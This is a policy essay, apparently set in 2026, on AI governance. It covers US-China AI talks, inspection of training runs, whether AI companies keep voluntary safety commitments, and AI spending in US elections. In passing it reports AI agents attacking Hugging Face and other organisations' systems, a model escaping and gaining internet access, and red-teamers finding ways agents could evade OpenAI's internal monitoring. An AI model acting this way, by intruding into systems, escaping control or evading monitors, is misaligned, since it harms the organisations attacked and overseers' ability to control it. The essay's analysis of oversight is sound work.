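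A panel like this could help leaders judge which game they are in. If American and Chinese scientists jointly concluded that a country racing alone would probably lose control of its own system, leaders in both countries would have more reason to believe it. But the panel can't inspect laboratories, and the government with the most information to share opposed its appointment.

Speaking in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and suggested the city as its headquarters. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The plan emphasises sharing technology with developing countries as well as agreeing on rules. This suits China, whose companies give away many of their best models and which would like American chip controls to look selfish. These interests do not make the offer insincere, but membership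 would not limit what Chinese developers build unless the members agreed on limits and a way to check them.

### Washington and Beijing start talking

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have made some progress through direct talks. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

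On 20 September, after talking to Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent told reporters in New York that the US had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Stanciuc notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the talks left out chip export controls. Excluding them made agreement easier, but it also meant the US wasn't offering its most valuable bargaining chip.

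Six days later both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. The White House said the two sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's statement said "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). More seriously, neither side explained what counts as an incident or what it would have to tell the other.

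In an interview published on 3 October, Bessent was still describing the notification process as something he planned to propose. He thought Beijing would accept because Chinese officials had not realised how powerful their own open models were, and gave the example of a Kimi model that had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Asked about AI executives who warned that they might lose control of their models, he said, "Well, then they should slow down." That answer fits oddly with the race argument, under which a slower America would lose to China whether the government or the companies decided to slow down.

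By 10 November the plan had grown, and Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

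According to Bessent, they did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He sometimes said "any military decisions" and sometimes "major military actions", and the difference matters because a drone that picks its own target may not be part of a major action. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

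None of this limits how capable a model can be. The channel may still be worth having, because without it a Chinese ministry that found an escaped American AI agent in its computers could easily mistake it for a deliberate attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline did not limit any weapons, and their first agreement that did came in 1972.

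### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Burnham wants a wider agreement, the Manchester Compact, based on the four principles he announced in November. The G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, is a sensible place to try, since it includes the US, China, the EU and India, and is much smaller than the UN.

It also works by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could block or weaken a text. Human oversight should be the easiest principle to agree on, because Trump and Xi have already accepted a military version of it. Independent checks will be harder, since it is hard to imagine China letting foreigners into DeepSeek or the Pentagon welcoming Chinese experts at OpenAI. Each country might instead use its own inspectors and share their conclusions, which would be much less intrusive but would require each government to trust the other's inspectors.

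### What inspectors would have to check

Inspection can make restraint worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma, provided the countries face the choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every year, and if one cheats, both race from then on. The cheater gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). Cheating then brings no net gain if a country values each year at least a third as much as the year before. If it takes two years to discover the cheating, the threshold rises to about 58%, so slow inspection works only between patient governments. It fails altogether if a one-year lead is enough to win permanently.

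A binding limit on training would require answers at three levels.

| What to verify | What outsiders can check today | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips: how many each country has, and where | Sales by a few large makers, customs records, estimates of factory output | A register of who holds each chip, and a way to trace resales and rentals |
| Large data centres: where they are and how powerful | Satellite images, power and cooling equipment, company statements | Access to confirm the estimates; small or disguised sites |
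| Training runs: what the chips are doing | Very little without the developer's help | Trusted records, inspectors on site, or monitoring built into chips |

The second row is the most encouraging, because a government could not hide a site the size of Colossus 2 for long. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's power from satellite images and its cooling equipment, and its computing capacity from company disclosures and information about Huawei's chips. Intelligence agencies can presumably make better estimates.

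But a photograph of a roof does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Horinger could complete ten training runs in a year, each of 10^26 operations, and look the same from above as if it had completed none. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government "cannot know how China is using and abusing compute" without something like a know-your-customer scheme, under which chip sellers and cloud companies check who their buyers are. The government would therefore have to learn more about its own companies' customers before it could verify much about China.

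In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to check training: chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and developers would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would compare snapshots from a sample of chips with the record, then repeat short stretches of the training to check that the record was accurate. The scheme could catch a large secret run without revealing the whole model. No two governments have tried anything like it, and inspectors would still need physical access to chips and confidence that nobody had tampered with them.

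Compute thresholds would have the same weaknesses in a treaty as in a national law. The limit would have to fall as methods improve, and each reduction would require inspecting more sites, including smaller ones.

The history of biological weapons illustrates the danger of an agreement without inspections. The 1972 convention banning them had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it and secretly built the world's largest biological weapons programme.

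### How to find out which game it is

The disagreement depends first on whether racing alone is dangerous for the racer, which test results can partly establish. If developers show that their control methods keep working as models become more capable, the lone racer's payoff looks more like 4, and the case for waiting for China gets stronger. If stronger models keep escaping from their developers, the payoff looks more like 2 or less. The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence of this danger, since American AI agents attacked a company founded and based in America, but it did too little damage to outweigh the value of a lead.

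Whether the other side would match restraint is easier to test on a small scale, and the incident channel offers a good opportunity. If Beijing or Washington used it to report an embarrassing failure of one of its own country's models before anyone else had found out, the gesture would be hard to fake and a reason to trust that government with something larger. If the two governments use the channel only to complain about each other's models, that will support the sceptics' doubts.

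Governments could also measure how much their own rules delay the release of AI models. Officials who review a model could publish when they received it, when they finished and when it went on sale. A few years of such records from the US, the EU and China would replace most of the guesswork.

The US and China could test verification by each declaring one large data centre, letting the other estimate its capacity from outside, and then admitting the other's inspectors to check the estimate. An error of 10% would make a limit on large sites look practical. If the estimate were wrong by a factor of three, negotiators would know that satellites were not enough and that any serious agreement had to start with inspectors inside data centres.

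## Do companies keep voluntary promises?

Governments have to decide how far to trust AI companies as well as foreign rivals. The Trump administration and Britain rely mainly on developers' cooperation. A statute adds burdens for little gain if developers keep their promises, but if they stop cooperating when a competitor gets close, a voluntary system fails when it is most needed. A good average record therefore proves less than it seems to, because a company could keep nineteen easy promises and break the one that would have delayed a dangerous model.

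### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test models for dangers, with help from outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and one another
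- protect the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who find flaws
- help people recognise AI-made audio and images
- report what their models can do, their limits and their proper uses
- research harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies meant to follow these commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. But nobody set up a way to monitor whether they did, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* President Trump left the commitments in place when he rescinded Biden's executive order.

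The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more demanding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three Chinese companies. Each promised to publish a safety framework, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already done, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Each also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below them. On paper, that goes further than California's SB 53, which doesn't ban unsafe releases.

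| Promise | How outsiders could recognise a breach |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Easily. Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published one by November 2025 |
| Test models for dangers (White House) | Partly, from the test results a company publishes |
| Protect model weights (White House) | Hardly at all, unless someone steals them or inspectors visit |
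| Hold back a model whose risks are intolerable (Seoul) | Only by seeing the company's own tests, and only if it has not moved the threshold |

The last promise matters most for catastrophic risk, and it is among the hardest to check.

### Scoring the companies

Wang and colleagues split the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They initially agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. For example, the commitments mention "protecting children" without explaining what a company has to do.

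OpenAI got 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple came last with 4 points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average was 16 points, or 53%.

Companies did well on promises that were easy to keep. All 16 reported their models' abilities, which also helps advertise the models. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who find flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, though Google and Microsoft would probably get it now, because they have since signed testing agreements with CAISI.

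A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company that had excellent security but didn't disclose it scored zero. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details about security can help thieves. High scores can also mislead: Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn, a child-safety group, although they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

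The scores also can't show that the commitments changed any company's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but companies that already did most of what the commitments asked may have been more willing to sign.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. More seriously, they found that the wording was often too vague to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Bengio and colleagues add that the frameworks typically set no numerical limit on risk and that no standard outside audit exists.

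### What outsiders found with more access

In October 2026 METR, the evaluation group, published two reviews that drew on more than public documents. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, though less because of its safeguards or training than because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, which will stop being true as models improve.

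Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's internal report, which was their only source. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but did neither.

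The second review covered OpenAI's monitoring of AI agents inside the company. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing the system, starting on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two could read OpenAI's internal code and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They found several weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

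OpenAI has since said it fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this (Collins, 2026, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*). OpenAI says its monitoring now covers reinforcement learning too.

Neither company had clearly broken a promise, but in both cases the public evidence made the company's precautions look better than they were. OpenAI, for example, has published a description of its monitoring, and a researcher scoring it from public documents might have given it full credit. The two companies also had the highest scores for the White House commitments.

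Anthropic has since given METR better access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

The arrangement still has limits. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Trusting METR's judgement is an improvement on trusting Anthropic's, but the public still can't check that evidence itself.

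### Changing a promise instead of breaking it

A company can change the rules it sets for itself. The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list updated thresholds for two dangers, automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. Even when a threshold stays the same, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is, explains that this is hard to judge partly because the models now do so well on Anthropic's best research tests that the tests no longer measure much.

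Anthropic also made a larger change in version 3 of its main safety framework, dropping its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin included this in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, answered that the company needed flexibility and listed steps it had taken for safety at commercial cost, including strong biological safeguards and support for SB 53.

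Amodei argues more broadly that a responsible company can raise standards for the whole industry, and can do so much more effectively from the frontier. He may be right, but a company that reasons this way will find it hard to keep any promise that would make it fall behind. The change is also in tension with the Seoul commitment to hold back a model whose risks are intolerable.

Calvin also criticised the separate "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53. He considers it weaker than the company's voluntary framework, and it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise little, so a company's legal framework may end up weaker than its voluntary one.

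### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The team was reportedly disbanded at the end of July, soon after the Hugging Face attack. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and quoted OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

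According to TNW, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle these subjects, so the two accounts differ mostly on whether that counts as disbanding the team. Specialists who work alongside engineers may have more influence than a separate team whose warnings are ignored. But OpenAI had already dissolved two earlier safety groups, and its head of safety systems and head of ethics both left this year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

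The reorganisation doesn't clearly break any commitment. It comes closest to breaking the White House commitment to empower trust and safety teams, for which OpenAI had received no point in 2024. But the reorganisation makes it harder for outsiders to know who inside the company would say that a model was too dangerous.

### Restraint that no law required

OpenAI has held back its own work several times. In early August it slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached what OpenAI called a critical threshold. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the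 company can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

Companies have also accepted scrutiny and published embarrassing facts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering the agents they use internally. Anthropic disclosed that one of its safeguard classifiers had a gap that nobody at the company noticed for eleven months. The disclosure was honest, but it also shows that a company can fail to keep a promise without knowing it.

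Outside scrutiny can help companies keep voluntary promises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting records to share with METR, the company found a fourth case of its models getting into other organisations' systems. Its July search had missed this case. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

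The pauses are evidence that companies sometimes put safety ahead of speed. But they were short, and OpenAI chose when each one ended. The September pause also came seven weeks after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers, and while Congress was considering several bills. Companies may keep voluntary promises partly to avoid binding rules. If so, a government that ruled out legislation might get less cooperation.

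During OpenAI's September pause, the White House announced another set of promises, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight signed by six companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Some of the audits are external, so the accord could fill the main gap in the 2023 commitments if the auditors are independent and publish what they find. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. By contrast, the administration's August framework for reviewing models is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether companies are following it.

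### Comparing promises with laws

Legal duties don't enforce themselves either, as OpenAI showed when it failed to report the May escape to the EU. Small fines may not help much. OpenAI's revenue is running at more than $40 billion a year, so SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about:

$1 million ÷ ($40 billion ÷ 525,600 minutes) ≈ 13 minutes of revenue

The useful comparison is between how well companies keep promises and how well the same companies obey laws with serious penalties, for the same kind of conduct. Evaluators with METR's level of access could apply the 30 White House indicators inside a company and compare the result with its public score, which would show how far its disclosure differs from its conduct. Researchers could also compare Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, with the companies that signed it, although Meta has the same underlying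 legal duties.

Incident reports offer a clearer test of whether companies need a law to make them act. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, whereas the EU's Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Until Australia's planned rules take effect, researchers can compare how quickly the same companies report incidents to the EU and to Australia. If companies now tell the EU within days but still take weeks to tell Australia, the difference is probably due to the law. If they tell both equally quickly, bad publicity and fear of future laws may be enough to make them report promptly.

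## Do voters, lawmakers and money push towards action?

Companies may keep their promises better when they expect a law, but legislators need a reason to pass one. Public opinion seems to give them only a weak reason. In polls, large majorities in the United States and Britain favour strict rules on AI, but people can agree with a rule without caring much about it. Far fewer rank AI among their country's main problems, and probably fewer still change their vote over it.

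### What people say when asked

AP-NORC, a polling centre, surveyed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 respondents called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers. Slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China, which is President Trump's main argument against slowing down. Respondents could call every goal extremely important, though, so the answers don't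 show what they would give up for human control.

Some polls have asked about superintelligence directly. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in late September and early October 2025, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was shown to be safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This figure includes people who would eventually allow superintelligence, so it doesn't show majority support for a permanent ban like the one in Senator Sanders's bill. YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults in Britain for ControlAI in January 2025 and found that 60% would outlaw the development of "smarter-than-human" AI and 87% would make developers prove their systems safe before release.

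Both groups campaign against superintelligence, and the wording of a question can greatly change a poll's result. In 2024 two organisations polled Californians about SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom later vetoed. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described a law requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. In its last poll, 70% supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% support after telling respondents that the bill would create a new regulatory agency, could cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines and might drive jobs out of the state.

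Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill and were reacting to the poll's description of it. In a campaign they would hear from both sides, so a poll that gave each side's best arguments would be a better guide to how well support would last.

### How much voters care

*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Both surveys came before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, so AI may rank higher now.

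Voters have been much firmer about data centres. They rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). This is impressive even though such measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their local area, mainly because of the environment and quality of life. These objections have little to do with whether anyone can control the AI models that the data centres run.

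A ballot measure also lets people vote against a data centre without abandoning their party. Changing parties over AI makes sense only for voters who think the other party would handle it better, and few Americans do. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

Still, a small group can decide a close election. A two-point win would have been a tie if 1% of voters had switched sides. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in some important races. The effect of that anger is hard to separate from everything else that went well for them. *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026) notes that the national climate was more than four points better for Democrats than public information had suggested.

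### What gets a legislator's attention

Before ChatGPT appeared, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment on American state legislators. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others only described the think tank. The stories and expert information emphasised either technological competition or ethical harm. The researchers recorded who clicked on a link, registered for a webinar or attended one.

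The stories included one about growing competition with China and one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Offices that received a story were 30% more likely to engage than those that received only the description, according to the researchers' article reposted by The Living Library. Expert information worked about as well. The researchers' LSE article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), adds that competition and ethics were equally engaging, regardless of party.

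This was a rare large experiment on real legislative offices, but it measured clicks rather than votes, and a member of staff may have done the clicking. The 30% increase is also relative, so if 10 offices in 100 would have clicked anyway, a story would add three more. The finding is mildly encouraging for people who worry about loss of control, because it suggests that they need not make every legislator an expert. But Williams was a real man whom police had arrested, and a story about a future catastrophe might not work as well.

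In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff examined whether the public leads federal policymakers on AI or follows them. He compared how each group talked about AI over time and tested whether changes in one group's discussion preceded changes in the other's. Public discussion preceded policymakers' attention to AI in general, but it preceded their attention to ethical implications only when people were discussing AI's economic side. Timing can't prove influence, but the result suggests that politicians are more receptive to worries about jobs than about principles.

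Officials' views on AI seem closer to public opinion than their laws are. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and 2023 and found that most supported government oversight of AI. Democrats were more consistently in favour, but by 2023 most Republicans also supported it. Many officials felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI.

### Two networks with opposite aims

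Much of the AI money in the 2026 midterms went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan reports that they spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, most of it from two rival networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it wants | Light regulation and one federal rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
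| Main known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, at least $12.5 million each | Anthropic, at least $20 million to the parent group; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races by late October |
| Biggest target | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

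The spending figures come from two pages of the writer Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed, *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Brad Carson, the campaigner against preemption, leads Public First's Democratic arm.

Anthropic gave its money on condition that nobody spend it on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because a group that pays for its staff and issue campaigns with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. The parent group, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* names Anthropic as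 the group's only publicly disclosed donor, which would leave about $60 million from unknown donors. Leading the Future's affiliate, Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose its donors either.

Meta has funded super PACs on AI policy in Texas and California, and both Meta and Google back another, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

### The campaign against Alex Bores

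Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him in the Democratic primary in June. Groups that favour AI regulation spent far more to help him. Stan puts Public First's spending at about $15 million, and Rogelberg counts $19 million across Public First and other groups. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

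The result is weak evidence of how AI money affects elections, because Lasher had been expected to win and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Leading the Future could call it a success because its target, Bores, lost. But Bores's supporters outspent the group by about two to one, so the result could equally suggest that AI money hurts whoever receives it. Lasher also pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, and told the companies he "won't be taking my cues from either of you". If Leading the Future wanted one fewer vote for regulation, the $8 million it spent didn't achieve that.

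The campaign may also have been meant to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to them. Bores warned that it would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress, according to Newsday (2026). If he was right, lawmakers would not introduce some bills they otherwise would have, and election results could not reveal that effect. But the campaign may also have backfired. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) says the industry's groups made AI a more visible issue for voters.

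### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a network funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake boasted of winning about 92% of its races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the safe races from the close ones:

- Where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, Fairshake won 74 out of 74.
- In competitive races it won 10 out of 18, or 56%.

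A group can build an excellent record of backing winners by giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. The donations may still buy goodwill, but the record doesn't show that they changed the result of any race.

Losing doesn't prove that money is useless, either, since donors often spend most where their candidate is in trouble. These are some of the closer races in which AI groups took part, mostly from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

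| Race | AI money | Result in November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: $810,000 for Republican Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants regulation: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
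| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Republican Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

Five of the six Republicans lost, and it made little difference which side of the AI dispute had helped or opposed them. The national swing to the Democrats explains this better than AI money does. The best evidence of a backlash comes from South Carolina, a strongly Republican state where Annie Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her. But nobody knows how Graham would have done without the money or the nickname.

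The industry seems to have noticed the danger. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In October Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million, which it could use to frighten members of the next Congress.

### Lobbying

Companies also pay lobbyists to influence the people who win. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying between January and March. At that rate, a two-year election cycle would cost them:

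8 quarters × $20 million = $160 million

That is about twice what AI super PACs spent on the midterms, though much of the lobbying was about other subjects, such as social media. The specialised AI developers started out spending much less. In 2024 OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying, nearly seven times as much as in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000.

Lobbying probably matters more than advertising for rules on frontier models. Voters have firm views about a data centre near their homes, but very few have a view on how often an auditor should visit a developer, so a lobbyist may get a clause changed without any public opposition.

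### How the parties divide

Republicans disagree most about whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. The White House and Senator Ted Cruz want preemption, but other Republicans distrust the technology companies or want to protect children and states' powers. In 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Cruz on a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, then abandoned the compromise. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri went further and joined a Democrat in proposing mandatory federal testing of advanced models.

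Democrats are divided over banning superintelligence and over building data centres. Sanders wants to halt construction, whereas Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, welcomed a $20 billion Amazon investment in 2025. Construction workers gain from these projects, but neighbours worry about electricity bills.

These arguments could become partisan. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes how early AI policymaking in the American states seemed bipartisan before it became polarised. Democratic state legislators are already more likely than Republicans to support bills protecting consumers from AI. Voters are less divided, at least on human control of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought it should be a high priority, but they differed much more over environmental harm.

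### Does politics favour rules on long-run risk?

There is a good case that voters, lawmakers and money push towards action. When most people agree with a rule but few think about it much, a legislator can vote for it without losing many supporters. Eight in ten Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, and the issue isn't identified with either party. The industry's money also looks less frightening after November, and Lasher's victory showed that the opponent of an AI safety candidate may adopt the same policies. Ortutay and Sanders note that some leaders of AI companies are also asking for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

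There is a case that politics favours action on jobs, children and electricity bills. Legislators have little time and tend to spend it on problems that constituents bring to them. A truck driver who expects to lose his job or a parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot can explain what they want, but nobody has yet lost a relative to an AI system that escaped human control. Voters have now turned out against data centres, and Schiff's findings suggest that economic worries reach policymakers more easily.

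The second case better describes what voters are demanding. Voters would probably accept rules on long-run risk, but they are not pushing hard for them, so action depends largely on a few committed legislators and on what AI agents do next. The polls on SB 1047 also suggest that a well-funded campaign warning about bureaucrats and lost jobs could make a popular safety bill unpopular.

The two agendas may still help each other. A halt to data-centre construction would limit the computing power available for training, even if its supporters wanted it for other reasons. Legislators could also attach testing requirements for frontier models to a popular bill on child safety.

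The new Congress's actions will be better evidence than the polls. If it passes a child-safety law quickly while the FRONTIER Act stays in committee, voters' present concerns are probably setting the agenda. A vote on preemption would show how many Republicans are willing to oppose the White House when doing so carries a political risk.

Researchers could also test whether Leading the Future's spending influenced lawmakers. They would have to compare the lawmakers it helped with similar ones it ignored, and account for what each had said about AI beforehand. Otherwise they might conclude that the group had changed lawmakers' views when it had only backed those who already agreed with it.
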